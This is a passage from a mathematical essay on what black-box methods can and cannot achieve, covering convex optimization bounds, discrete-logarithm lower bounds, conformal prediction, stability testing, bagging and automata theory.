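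Algorithms with the same average performance can still differ in other respects. One might do much better than another on a few functions and slightly worse on many others. Someone who mainly wants to avoid doing much worse than the alternative could prefer the first algorithm without knowing anything about the problem.

### Convex functions as black boxes

A searcher who doesn't have the function's full formula may still know that it is convex. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, so it can be shaped like a bowl but can't have two separate valleys. In the 1970s, Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed a theory of how many queries it takes to minimize such a function.

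In their model, a method submits a point to an oracle and receives the function's value and a subgradient at that point. For a function of one variable, a subgradient is the slope of a line that touches the graph at that point and never goes above it. Where the graph is smooth, there is only one such slope. At a corner, such as the lowest point of |*x*|, there are many, and the oracle returns one of them.

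When a function is convex, each query gives information about the whole function. If the value at *x* = 3 is 5 and the slope is 2, the function is at least 5 + 2(*x* − 3) everywhere, so its lowest point can't be to the right of 3. With one variable, the searcher can keep halving the interval, as when searching a sorted list. With *n* variables, each query still rules out everything on one side of a hyperplane, but the number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to *n*.

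For problems with a very large number of variables, *n*, some methods need a number of queries that barely depends on *n* but grows quickly as the allowed error shrinks. *First-Order Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Large-Scale Optimization, I*, by Juditsky and Nemirovski, quantifies this trade-off. Suppose the function's value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the search takes place in a ball of radius 1. To guarantee an error of at most ε, any method that uses only values and subgradients needs on the order of *n* or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller.

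The 1/ε² can be explained with a game in which an adversary hides a million signs *sᵢ*, each +1 or −1. The function is the largest of the million terms *sᵢxᵢ*.

1. The function is lowest where every coordinate has size 0.001 and the opposite sign to its *s*. Its value there is −0.001.
2. The oracle's answer to a query is the largest term and its slope. This reveals the sign of one coordinate and nothing about the signs that are still hidden, except that their terms are no larger.
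3. The adversary doesn't need to fix the signs in advance. For each query, it finds the hidden coordinate that is furthest from zero. If this could produce the largest term, the adversary chooses the sign that makes the term positive and reports it. Otherwise it reports the largest term whose sign is already fixed. Later choices can never contradict these answers.
4. After 999,999 queries, at least one sign is still hidden. Whatever point the searcher proposes, the adversary can choose that sign so that its term is zero or more. The function's value at the proposed point is then at least 0.001 above the minimum.

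Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 therefore takes at least a million queries. Simple methods that repeatedly step against the subgradient come close to this limit, so no method within the model can do much better.

In *Convex Optimization*, Bubeck (2014) considers such matching upper and lower bounds the mathematical strength of the black-box model, since they give a complete theory. The model also suited the software of the time. Users wrote a subroutine that returned values and gradients, and the optimization package had no access to its internal workings. In *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) recall that by the mid-1980s almost every important question in the field seemed to have an answer.

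In the game with hidden signs, however, queries are needed only because the signs are hidden. Anyone who can read the signs can write down the lowest point without making a query. Bubeck calls the black-box model "extremely wasteful" for typical problems in machine learning, where the user has the complete formula of the function to be minimized.

### Rounding off the corners

Nesterov's *Smooth minimization of non-smooth functions* (2005) uses such formulas to reduce the number of steps from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. The method works on functions that can be written explicitly as a maximum, as in the game with hidden signs.

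Functions without corners are much easier to minimize. If the slope changes at a rate of at most *L*, a method that Nesterov published in 1983 needs only about √(*L*/ε) queries. The idea of the 2005 method is to replace a function that has corners with a smooth one that is almost the same. The function |*x*| is the simplest example:

1. Write |*x*| as a maximum. It is the largest value that *ux* can take when *u* is between −1 and 1.
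2. Subtract a small penalty, *μu*²/2, before taking the maximum. The result is *x*²/(2*μ*) when *x* is between −*μ* and *μ*, and |*x*| − *μ*/2 everywhere else. A small parabola has replaced the corner.
3. The new function is never more than *μ*/2 below the old one, and its slope changes at a rate of at most 1/*μ*.
4. Set *μ* equal to ε. The smoothing then adds an error of at most ε/2, and *L* is 1/ε. The 1983 method needs about √(*L*/ε) steps, which is now 1/ε.

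At ε = 0.001, constants aside, this takes about 1,000 steps instead of 1,000,000.

The result doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the smoothing uses information that the oracle doesn't provide. Suppose a function is the largest of three linear pieces, and at some point their values are 5, 4.999 and −20. The oracle returns the value 5 and the slope of the first piece. One standard way to smooth such a function is to average the slopes, giving more weight to pieces with higher values. With *μ* = 0.001, the first slope gets 73% of the weight, the second gets 27%, and the third gets practically none. Nobody can calculate this average from the oracle's answer, which doesn't include the second slope.

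In his lecture *Looking into the Black Box. Structural Optimization* (2012), Nesterov explained the speed-up by saying that "our problem is not in a black box." The new method uses the extra information, but each step takes about as long as a step of the old one because a program that looks for the largest piece usually has to evaluate all the pieces anyway.

The constants matter in practice. In a game where two players each have 10,000 strategies and the payoffs are between −1 and 1, the guarantee in Nesterov's lecture requires about 3,700 steps to find the best mixture of strategies with an error ε of at most 0.01. The guarantee that Juditsky and Nemirovski prove for a good black-box method requires about 184,000. That is about 50 times as many steps, although 1/ε² is 100 times as large as 1/ε.

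### Interior-point methods

With more structure, the number of steps can grow with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. Interior-point methods achieve this, and Nesterov and Nemirovski developed their general theory between 1988 and 1994. These methods rewrite the problem as minimizing a linear function over a convex set, which is always possible for a convex problem. They then add a barrier, a function that rises to infinity at the edge of the set.

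Suppose the task is to find the smallest *x* that is at least 1. A suitable barrier is −ln(*x* − 1). The method minimizes *tx* − ln(*x* − 1), where *t* weights the original goal relative to the barrier. The minimum is at *x* = 1 + 1/*t*, which is 1.1 when *t* is 10 and 1.001 when *t* is 1,000. Each tenfold increase in *t* gives one more correct decimal place.

The method raises *t* gradually and finds each new minimum with Newton's method, which predicts a function's minimum from its slope and curvature. The prediction is reliable only if the old minimum is close to the new one and the curvature doesn't change too quickly between them. Nesterov and Nemirovski therefore require the barrier to be self-concordant, which limits how quickly its curvature can change relative to the curvature itself. The logarithm meets this condition.

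For a problem with *m* linear constraints, the barrier is a sum of *m* logarithms, and the method takes on the order of √*m* × ln(*m*/ε) steps to reach an error of ε. Ignoring constant factors, a problem with 10,000 constraints takes about 1,600 steps for an error of 0.001 and 2,300 for an error of 0.000001. Nesterov's smoothing method would need about 1,000 steps for the larger error and 1,000,000 for the smaller.

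Writing down the barrier requires knowing the constraints, and an oracle that only reports whether a point satisfies them isn't enough. The method still applies widely despite this dependence on internal detail. Nesterov lists barriers for many common shapes, including balls, cones and sets of matrices, and users can add these together to build barriers for more complicated sets. He also gives a universal barrier that works for convex sets in general, with a step count that depends on the number of variables. It is rarely practical, because it involves the volume of a body with as many dimensions as there are variables. The method's generality is therefore limited mainly by which barriers people can calculate, since a suitable one always exists.

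In applications, even that limit excludes few problems. Gasnikov and colleagues report that, by the early 2000s, interior-point methods had almost the same range of practical uses as black-box methods and generally performed better where they could be used. A method can therefore use a problem's internal structure and lose little generality. Juditsky and Nemirovski even claim that convex problems in applications always come with a lot of known structure.

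Black-box methods still have advantages. Some also need a number of queries that grows only with log(1/ε), although it is proportional to the number of variables, *n*. Bubeck describes the gain from interior-point methods as quadratic, which roughly means that √*n* replaces *n*. But according to Juditsky and Nemirovski, each interior-point step takes something like *n*³ arithmetic operations. At a trillion operations per second, a step would take a millisecond for 1,000 variables and more than eleven days for a million.

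For the largest problems, Juditsky and Nemirovski therefore recommend methods that use only values and subgradients, when moderate accuracy is enough. Bubeck adds that many of these methods tolerate errors in the oracle's answers, which is useful in machine learning, where programs often estimate gradients from a small sample of the data.

Using the structure of problems also left the field without a unified theory. In the black-box model, one system of lower bounds covered every class of problem. Gasnikov and colleagues note that no such system covers all the kinds of structure researchers now use, and that how to classify problems by their structure is still an open question. Methods that use structure remain widely applicable, but theorists have fewer general results about the best possible performance.

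### Discrete logarithms

A person who optimizes a function usually has a formula that helps. Cryptographers rely on problems, such as the discrete logarithm problem, where the formulas are known but nobody has found a way to exploit them.

The discrete logarithm problem concerns groups, which are sets with an operation, such as multiplication, that combines any two elements into another and can be undone. In the groups that matter here, every element is a power of a single element *g*, and the problem is to find *x* from *g* and *gˣ*. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. These 11 numbers form a group, and the discrete logarithm of 13 is 7 because 13 is seventh in the list. Cryptographic groups can have around 2²⁵⁶ elements, which is too many to list.

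In *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems*, Shoup (1997) studied what he called generic algorithms, which treat the group as a black box. Each group element has a unique label, but the algorithm can't exploit any other property of the labels. It can give an oracle the labels of two elements and receive the label of their product or quotient.

A well-known generic method finds logarithms in a group of *p* elements in about √*p* steps. To find the logarithm of 13 in the small group, it stores the first few powers of 2 (1, 2, 4 and 8), then divides 13 by 2⁴ repeatedly until the result is one of the stored powers. One division is enough here, because 13 divided by 16 is 8 modulo 23, and 8 is 2³. So 13 is 2⁴ × 2³, and its logarithm is 7.

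Shoup proved that no generic algorithm can do substantially better when *p* is prime:

1. The algorithm starts with *g* and *gˣ*. Everything it can make from them has the form *g* to the power *a* + *bx*, where it knows *a* and *b* but not *x*.
2. If the labels are random, a new label gives useful information only through whether it matches an earlier one.
3. Two different expressions, such as 3 + 2*x* and 7 + 5*x*, can be equal modulo *p* for at most one value of *x*. Comparing two labels therefore tests at most one possible answer.
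4. After *m* queries there are about *m*²/2 pairs of labels, so the algorithm has tested at most about *m*²/2 of the *p* possible answers.

To have a good chance of success, an algorithm must make about √*p* queries. For *p* near 2²⁵⁶, that is about 2¹²⁸ queries, or 3 × 10³⁸. An algorithm that made 2¹⁰⁰ queries would succeed less than once in 10¹⁷ attempts.

The bound depends on how one defines the black box. In an earlier model by László Babai and Endre Szemerédi, an element can have several labels, so an algorithm must query the oracle to find out whether two labels refer to the same element. Shoup notes that the bound then rises from √*p* to *p*. More powerful queries lower the bound. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm also uses only the group operation, but it can apply the operation to many elements in superposition, and a large enough quantum computer would need far fewer than √*p* steps.

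#### Using the labels

In the group of powers of 2 modulo 23, the labels are whole numbers, and whole numbers have prime factors. Index calculus uses this fact. It first finds the logarithms of some small primes and then connects the target to them:

1. 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 modulo 23, and 9 is 3 × 3. So twice the logarithm of 3 must equal 5, up to a multiple of 11. The logarithm of 3 is therefore 8, since 2 × 8 = 5 + 11.
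2. Multiply the target, 13, by 2. The result is 26, which leaves a remainder of 3.
3. The logarithm of 13 is therefore one less than the logarithm of 3, which makes it 7.

The saving is negligible in a group of 11 elements but enormous in a large one. For the multiplicative groups of finite fields, which include the nonzero numbers modulo a prime, index calculus takes far fewer than √*p* steps. Shoup's bound still holds, because it doesn't cover algorithms that factor the labels.

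An algorithm may also be able to use only some of the labels. In *The Structured Generic-Group Model*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Henzinger and Wu calculated that an algorithm that can exploit the structure of a fraction δ of the elements still needs on the order of 1/δ or √*p* steps, whichever is smaller. It has to try roughly 1/δ random multiples of the target before it finds one with usable structure. When √*p* is 2¹²⁸, the bound falls to 2⁴⁰ steps if one element in 2⁴⁰ is usable, but stays at 2¹²⁸ if only one in 2²⁰⁰ is. The model covers basic index calculus, although the researchers had not yet tried to include its most advanced versions.

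The elements of an elliptic curve group are points whose coordinates satisfy a certain equation, and the group operation combines two points into a third. For a well-chosen curve, nobody knows how to split points into simpler ones as index calculus splits 9 into 3 × 3. Shoup wrote in 1997 that only generic algorithms were known for elliptic curves. Researchers have since learned to attack some special curves with index calculus, but Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues report that generic algorithms are still the best available for many standard ones. On these curves, an attacker currently gains little from knowing the group's details instead of treating it as a black box.

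Shoup's proof doesn't establish that elliptic curves are safe, because, as Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues warn, a generic lower bound means only that "any fast algorithm must be non-generic". They also mention artificial problems that are hard for generic algorithms but easy in every actual group. Confidence in elliptic curves therefore rests partly on Shoup's proof and partly on the failure of many attempts to find usable structure.

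Theorems like these establish how much worse algorithms perform when they ignore structure in a precisely defined class of problems, but not how often a new problem will have usable structure. Convex optimization and cryptography are both poor samples for estimating that frequency. Engineers often reformulate problems to make them convex so that efficient methods apply, while cryptographers avoid a group once someone has found a fast way to compute its logarithms.

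## Statistical guarantees that assume nothing about the model

Most theorems about black boxes in complexity theory, optimization and cryptography state limits on what black-box methods can do. Statisticians have also proved a useful guarantee. Their technique, called conformal prediction, takes almost any prediction program, including one they know nothing about, and adds an error bar that contains the true answer with a chosen probability.

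*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's model predicts one number from a patient's age, family history and symptoms, and the doctor wants to turn that number into a range, such as 10 to 15 mmHg.

### Split conformal prediction

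The simplest version of the technique, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Divide the records of past patients into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train a model on the training set, using any method.
3. Use the model to predict the outcome of each calibration patient, and record the size of each error.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For *m* calibration patients and a target of 90%, take the error at position 0.9 × (*m* + 1), rounded up, and call it *E*.
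5. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus *E*.

With 99 calibration patients, the position is 0.9 × 100, so *E* is the 90th smallest error. If *E* is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a drop of 12, the doctor reports a range of 6 to 18.

The range contains the new patient's true outcome if the model's error for that patient is at most *E*. If the patients are exchangeable, meaning their records are equally likely to come in any order, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any position when all 100 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It is at most *E* if it is among the first 90, so the range contains the true outcome with probability 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

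This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so even a model that always predicts zero would get the same guarantee. The model's quality affects only the width of the ranges, which would be large in that case because the errors would be large. Barber and colleagues cite a proof by Lei and others that, under certain assumptions, including an accurate model, the ranges are almost as narrow as they would be if we knew the exact distribution of the data. A result that treats the model as a black box can therefore be very general without being weak.

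The guarantee does require the patients to be exchangeable. If the clinic starts treating much older people than those in the calibration set, the 90% figure no longer holds. The figure is also an average over possible calibration sets. If patients are independent, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets of 99 patients. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that the unmodified method controls this variation.

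Split conformal prediction can probably be improved on, even by its own standards. *Inductive randomness predictors* (2025) describes it as inadmissible, meaning that some other method is never worse and sometimes better. It is still an open question whether any such method is clearly more useful.

### Coverage for each patient

A method can meet a 90% target by being right about every patient in a 90% majority and wrong about every patient in the remaining 10%, so meeting the target does little to protect patients in the minority.

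Split conformal prediction can behave almost this badly. Suppose 5% of patients have a condition that makes the model's errors very large. A calibration set of 99 patients will include about five of them, so the 90th smallest error will nearly always belong to someone without the condition. The resulting range is too narrow for everyone with the condition. About 95% of the other patients get a correct range, so about 90% of all patients do.

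Statisticians call the overall guarantee marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is stronger and requires the range to have a 90% chance of containing the true value for each possible input. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution of data. If a method did, its ranges would have infinite average length at almost every input, except those with a positive probability of recurring exactly.

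The new patient's exact measurements probably match nobody's in the records. People with those measurements might react quite differently from everyone else, and no finite set of records can rule this out, so the doctor would have to allow for any outcome. One method does satisfy the requirement, but it is useless. For each patient, it reports "any number at all" with probability 90% and an empty range otherwise, which makes it right 90% of the time for everyone.

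Barber and colleagues therefore tried a weaker requirement. In this example, it would be 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. The doctor can achieve this by aiming for 99% coverage overall. Only 1% of patients then get a wrong range, and even if all of them belong to the same 10% group, the range is right for 90% of that group. With 99 calibration patients, the doctor would use the largest error instead of the 90th smallest. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the ideal range becomes 57% wider.

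Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than that solution, even though it looks crude. If the probability of seeing any exact input again is zero, any method that meets the weaker requirement must produce ranges at least as long, on average, as those from this solution or a slight variation of it.

#### What extra assumptions buy

The requirement is demanding because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients with nothing in common. The problem becomes easy if the doctor lists a few groups in advance. For example, calibrating separately on 99 patients under 25 and 99 older ones gives 90% coverage in each group.

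Barber and colleagues also provide a method for groups that overlap. It calculates an error limit for each sufficiently large group and gives each patient the highest limit among the groups they belong to. Whether the ranges are narrow enough to be useful depends on how varied the groups are, which they measure by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If *d* measurements describe each patient and each group is everyone within a certain distance of a given patient, the VC dimension is *d* + 1. The method works well when the VC dimension is small relative to the number of records. When it is more than about twice that number, methods whose guarantee covers all exchangeable data can again do no better than the crude solution.

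Another option is to assume smoothness, meaning that similar patients have similar distributions of outcomes. Coverage at each input can then approach the target as the number of records grows, but there is no exact guarantee for a given number of records.

Researchers are still looking for useful guarantees between marginal and conditional coverage. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes many recent attempts, along with impossibility results that apply even to relaxed goals. In *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, Medarametla and Candès (2021) found that, without assumptions about the distribution, finding a range for the median outcome of patients with given measurements is as hard as finding one for a single patient's outcome.

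Opening the model would not remove these limits, because the impossibility results apply to every procedure that turns data into ranges, including those that use all the numbers inside a model. The doctor lacks knowledge about patients, and the assumptions that help are about patients. As with Rice's theorem, the weakness comes from the size of the class.

### Testing whether a learning algorithm is stable

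When records are scarce, people may not want to set some aside for calibration. Other methods train on all the data and estimate the errors by leaving out one record at a time. Their guarantees typically require the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns a data set into a model, to be stable. For data sets of size *n*, an algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable if removing one record changes the prediction for a new input by more than ε with probability at most δ.

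Mathematicians have proved stability for some simple algorithms, such as nearest-neighbour methods, which make predictions from the most similar records. Many modern algorithms are too complicated for such a proof. In *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, Kim and Barber (2022) asked whether running an algorithm and watching what it does could establish that it is stable.

In their definition of a black-box test, the tester starts with *N* complete records and possibly some inputs without outcomes, and can't examine how the algorithm works. In each round, the tester builds a data set, runs the algorithm on it, and evaluates the resulting model at chosen inputs. The data set can be a sample of the real records, an altered version of them, or entirely invented, and its design can depend on everything the tester has seen so far. After any number of rounds, the tester either declares the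 algorithm stable or declines to.

Kim and Barber also require the test to be valid without assumptions. If an algorithm isn't stable, the test may declare it stable with probability at most α, whatever the algorithm and whatever the distribution of the data. They proved that a stable algorithm then passes with probability at most

α × ((1 − δ\*)/(1 − δ))^κ,

or 1 if this is larger. Here δ\* is the true probability that removing a record changes the prediction by more than ε. The exponent κ is the smaller of *N*/*n* and (*N* + *M*)/(*n* + 1), where *M* is the number of inputs without outcomes. It is roughly the number of separate data sets of size *n* that the tester can make from real records.

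Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and the algorithm is perfectly stable, so that δ\* is zero:

| κ | Highest possible chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 22 | 100% |

A test that ignored the algorithm and returned "stable" at random 10% of the time would also satisfy the validity requirement. When κ is 1, the best possible test is barely better than this random one.

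#### Why more runs don't help

The proof uses an unstable algorithm that the tester can't distinguish from the stable one. For κ = 1 and data sets of 1,000 records, it works roughly like this:

1. Choose an exact outcome value that the test has no chance of trying. One must exist, because there are more real numbers than any sequence of runs can include.
2. Alter the algorithm so that it behaves as before unless its data contain this value. If they do, its predictions swing wildly with the number of records.
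3. Alter the population so that the value occurs in about one record in 9,400. A data set of 1,000 then contains it slightly more than 10% of the time, which makes the altered algorithm unstable.
4. In the remaining cases, nearly 90%, the tester's own 1,000 records don't contain the value, and every run gives the same result as before. The altered algorithm therefore passes at least about 0.9 times as often as the original.
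5. The altered algorithm may pass at most 10% of the time, so the original can pass at most about 10%/0.9, or 11%.

With 22,000 real records, the tester would have a 90% chance of seeing the value, which is why the limit rises with κ. Baker, Gill and Solovay used a similar argument when they hid a string that a machine had never queried.

A simple test reaches the limit. With one data set, the tester trains the algorithm with and without the last record and compares the two predictions for a new input. If they differ by more than ε, the tester does not declare the algorithm stable. Otherwise, the tester declares it stable with probability 1/9. An unstable algorithm's predictions are within ε of each other at most 90% of the time, so it passes at most 0.9 × 1/9 = 10% of the time. A perfectly stable algorithm passes 11% of the time. Resampling the data, simulating more of it, or running the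 algorithm a million more times can't improve on this.

Someone who could read the code might spot the hidden trigger. But Kim and Barber found that the tester gains little from knowing that the algorithm always produces very simple models, such as straight-line formulas, because the way it chooses the formula can still be arbitrarily complicated.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers who want to understand how an algorithm behaves on small data sets may have enough records for a powerful test. But an analyst who needs stability to justify an error bar will usually train on all the available records, so κ is about 1.

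#### Finite data and limited computing

The proof relies on a value that the tester never tries. If the data have only finitely many possible values, a tester with enough computing power could try them all. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the result to this case and adds a budget *B*, the total number of records the tester can feed to the algorithm over all runs.

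They found three upper limits on the chance of passing, and the lowest one applies. The first is Kim and Barber's formula with *B*/*n* as the exponent. For data sets of 1,000 and a budget of 10,000, this limit is 29% in the example above, however many real records the tester has.

The other two limits come from the number of possible outcomes and the number of possible inputs. Each is close to Kim and Barber's limit divided by the share of possible values that the budget leaves untried. If each input consists of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. A budget of 10,000 leaves 99% of them untried, so a tester with 1,000 real records still has at most about an 11% chance of recognizing a perfectly stable algorithm. A budget of a million leaves less than 5% untried, and this limit no longer restricts the tester.

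Luo and Barber conclude that when real data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only universally valid way to certify stability. Such a search is feasible for a short questionnaire but not for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, of which there are about 10²³⁶.

### A model and the algorithm that produced it

The same difficulty affects the more common question of how accurate an algorithm is. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish between evaluating a fitted model and evaluating the algorithm that produced it. The error of a fitted model is its average error on new inputs. The error of an algorithm is that error averaged over all the training sets the algorithm might have received.

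People often confuse the performance of a fitted model with the average performance of the algorithm that produced it. A paper may claim that logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, performs well on some problem, when it tested only one fitted model on records held out from training. Suppose an algorithm produces a model with a 5% error rate from 80% of training sets and a model with a 50% error rate from the rest, for an average error rate of 14%. An analyst who trains it once will probably get a good model. Testing that model on a million held-out records would measure its 5% error rate very precisely, but wouldn't reveal that the algorithm fails on other training sets.

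Suppose the analyst wants to certify an error rate below 10%, with at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly. For a fitted model, 29 held-out records are enough if the model gets them all right, because a model with an error rate of 10% or more would get all 29 right with probability at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. For the algorithm, the same test requires 29 separate training sets, each with one extra record to test the resulting model. If each training set has 1,000 records, the test needs about 29,000 records in total.

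Luo and Barber proved that no black-box test can do much better. Let *R* be the algorithm's true error rate, τ the threshold, and *R*ₘₐₓ the error rate of the worst possible model. For large *N*, the chance of certifying the algorithm is at most about

α × (1 + (τ − *R*)/(*R*ₘₐₓ − τ))^(*N*/*n*).

In the example, α is 0.05 and τ is 0.1. If the algorithm never makes a mistake and the worst possible model is always wrong, the limit is 0.05 × (1/0.9)^(*N*/*n*), which reaches 100% only when *N* is more than 28 times *n*. When *N* is barely larger than *n*, it is hard to certify even that an algorithm beats a coin toss. If "yes" and "no" answers are equally common, a perfect algorithm passes such a test at most about 10% of the time.

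If errors can be arbitrarily large, as with squared error, no black-box test has more than an α chance of certifying any algorithm, because a very rare failure can still make the average error enormous.

An analyst with a fixed number of records could evaluate the algorithm on smaller training sets, which would leave more records for testing. But algorithms usually produce less accurate models from less data, so the analyst would be certifying a worse procedure than the one they want to use.

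Luo and Barber found that stability helps only if it is so strong that nearly all training sets produce models with about the same error, and in that case evaluating one model is enough. Any weaker stability assumption of the kind they studied leaves the limit unchanged. They had expected that stability might help because many other guarantees depend on it.

Similar limits apply to comparing two algorithms. A researcher who shows that a new learning algorithm beats an old one on a particular data set usually means to imply that it will do so on others, but the experiment directly compares only two fitted models.

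### Bagging

An analyst who can't find out whether an algorithm is stable can use it inside a procedure that is. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same algorithm on many random samples of the data, called bags, and averages the predictions of the resulting models. Soloff, Barber and Willett proved in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) that the averaged version of any algorithm is stable if the algorithm's outputs lie in a fixed range.

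The base algorithm can be as unstable as one likes, and the procedure uses it only as a black box. The theorem also assumes nothing about where the data came from. It applies to every data set and every input, even an input unlike anything in the data. Its conditions concern the outer procedure and the outputs:

- The base algorithm's outputs lie in a fixed range, here from 0 to 1.
- The sampling treats all records alike. Each has the same probability *p* of being in a bag, and *p* is neither 0 nor 1.
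- The presence of one record in a bag doesn't make the presence of another more likely.
- After the removal of a record, the new bags follow the same distribution as those original bags that happened not to contain it.
- The final prediction is the average over all possible bags. Using a finite number adds an error.

Stability here means that, for a given data set and input, at most a fraction δ of the records would change the prediction by more than ε if someone removed them. Soloff and colleagues proved that this holds whenever

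δε² ≥ (1/4*n*) × (*p*/(1 − *p*) + *q*/(1 − *p*)²).

The number *q* measures how much the presence of one record in a bag reduces the chance that another record is in it. It is zero if the analyst decides separately for each record whether to include it.

Suppose there are 1,000 records, and the analyst tosses a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into a bag. Then *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0, and the right-hand side is 1/4,000. Setting δ = 0.1 allows ε = 0.05, so at most 100 of the records can change the prediction by more than 0.05.

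This is because the records' total influence is limited. Predictions vary between bags because of the 1,000 coin tosses, but they all lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4. Since the tosses are independent, the squares of the 1,000 changes, one for the removal of each record, add up to at most 1/4. A change of more than 0.05 adds more than 0.0025 to this sum, so fewer than 100 records can cause a change that large.

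A single record can still account for the whole amount. For example, a base algorithm might memorize its data and return 1 if the new input is in the data and 0 otherwise. If exactly one record matches the input, half the bags contain it and the average is 0.5. Removing that record lowers the average to 0, a change of 0.5, whose square is 1/4. Bagging therefore can't guarantee that every record has a small effect unless each bag contains only a small share of the data, which tends to make the models less accurate.

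Soloff and colleagues also proved that, for sampling without replacement, nobody can improve their guarantee by more than a constant factor without assuming more about the base algorithm. For algorithms with unbounded outputs, one version of the theorem measures changes relative to how much the predictions vary between bags, and another clips predictions to a range taken from the data, such as the range of observed outcomes.

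The finite number of bags is a more practical limitation. With about 3,000 bags, the guarantee in the example weakens to a change of at most 0.1 for at least 80% of the records. Soloff and colleagues acknowledge that training about as many models as there are records is typically unrealistic. Stability also doesn't imply accuracy, since an algorithm that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly stable.

The guarantee nevertheless avoids Kim and Barber's limit. A tester who received a bagged algorithm as a sealed program, with only enough real records for one training set, could hardly ever certify it as stable. But the person who assembled it can prove that it is stable without running it, because they know that the last step is an average over bags. The proof analyzes the structure of the outermost layer and works for every bounded algorithm placed inside.

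Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, extend the result from removing one record to removing several. They also prove that this stability lets some error-bar methods guarantee coverage for an analyst's particular training set, instead of only on average over training sets. Luo and Barber suggest studying other partly open systems, such as a complex algorithm that extracts features and passes them to a simple regression. How much a tester would gain from knowing only the regression step is still an open question.

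## What behaviour alone reveals about internal structure

People can sometimes work out part of what must be inside a black box from its behaviour alone, although the slogan from the 2022 exchange presents black-box study and knowledge of structure as alternatives. For several kinds of system, mathematicians have proved which part can be worked out this way.

Wentworth's *Gears vs Behavior* (2019) starts with a gearbox that has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. One box has three gears and another has five, but the wheel responds to the crank in the same way in both. A statistical model trained on hundreds of thousands of measurements could predict the wheel's rotation almost perfectly without showing how many gears there are. A gears-level model would specify the number of gears, so opening the box could prove it wrong even if it predicted every output correctly.

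Not knowing the internal structure matters when conditions change. If people have only turned the crank by hand, their data don't show what happens when a fast motor turns it. The box may also have an untried switch that disconnects the gears. Someone who has seen the gears can predict what will happen in both cases.

Some internal parts can be detected from a system's behaviour. A flywheel is a heavy wheel that keeps spinning after the crank stops, so the output of a box containing one depends on earlier turns of the crank as well as the current one. If the data show no such dependence, the box probably has no flywheel, or only one that is small or barely connected to the output.

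Background knowledge can extend this kind of inference. In the 19th century the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small biases. Nobody could infer the shape of a die from the frequencies alone, but in 1979 E. T. Jaynes combined them with the knowledge that drilling the pips removes a little mass from each face and that the last cut in making a die is the hardest to get even. He concluded that the white die was slightly shorter between the 3 and the 4, and that the pips had moved its centre of mass. Together these defects explained all of the bias. Anyone who found the die could check the first conclusion with calipers.

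### The smallest machine with a given behaviour

The flywheel test works because a system whose behaviour depends on the past must store something about it. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, proved in the late 1950s, makes this precise for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it at the end.

Two strings are equivalent if the correct answers stay the same whenever we add the same ending to both. If this sorts all strings into finitely many groups, the smallest automaton that produces the correct answers has exactly one state per group, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. If there are infinitely many groups, no finite automaton produces the correct answer for every string.

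Suppose the machine has to answer "yes" when a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s:

1. The strings 0 and 11 both contain an even number of 1s. Whatever we add to them, the two totals are both even or both odd, so the strings are equivalent.
2. The strings 0 and 1 are not equivalent. With nothing added, the first needs a "yes" and the second needs a "no".
3. Every string belongs with 0 or with 1, so there are two groups, even and odd.
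4. The smallest machine therefore has two states. Reading a 1 switches it to the other state, and reading a 0 leaves it where it is.

A machine that distinguishes even inputs from odd ones must be in different states after reading 0 and after reading 1, because it would give both strings the same answer if it were in the same state. Every machine with this behaviour must therefore have at least two states and use different states for even and odd inputs, whether it is made of brass wheels or software.

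A machine that answers "yes" whenever it has received an even number of 1s needs only two states, but machines with more states can behave identically. One four-state machine counts 1s from zero to three, then returns to zero, and answers "yes" when the count is zero or two. Another tracks whether the numbers of 1s and 0s are even, but uses only the 1s to answer. No experiment limited to inputs and outputs can distinguish these three machines.

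Behaviour alone reveals only the internal structure that all machines with that behaviour share. This is a problem for the argument from specificity, because "it keeps even apart from odd" describes the inside of a machine but is true of every machine that does the task.

#### Finite experiments

The Myhill–Nerode theorem starts from the machine's complete behaviour on infinitely many strings. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn in finite time. He proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, another machine with different behaviour would have given the same results. For example, a machine could report even and odd correctly for the first 1,000 symbols and answer "no" from then on.

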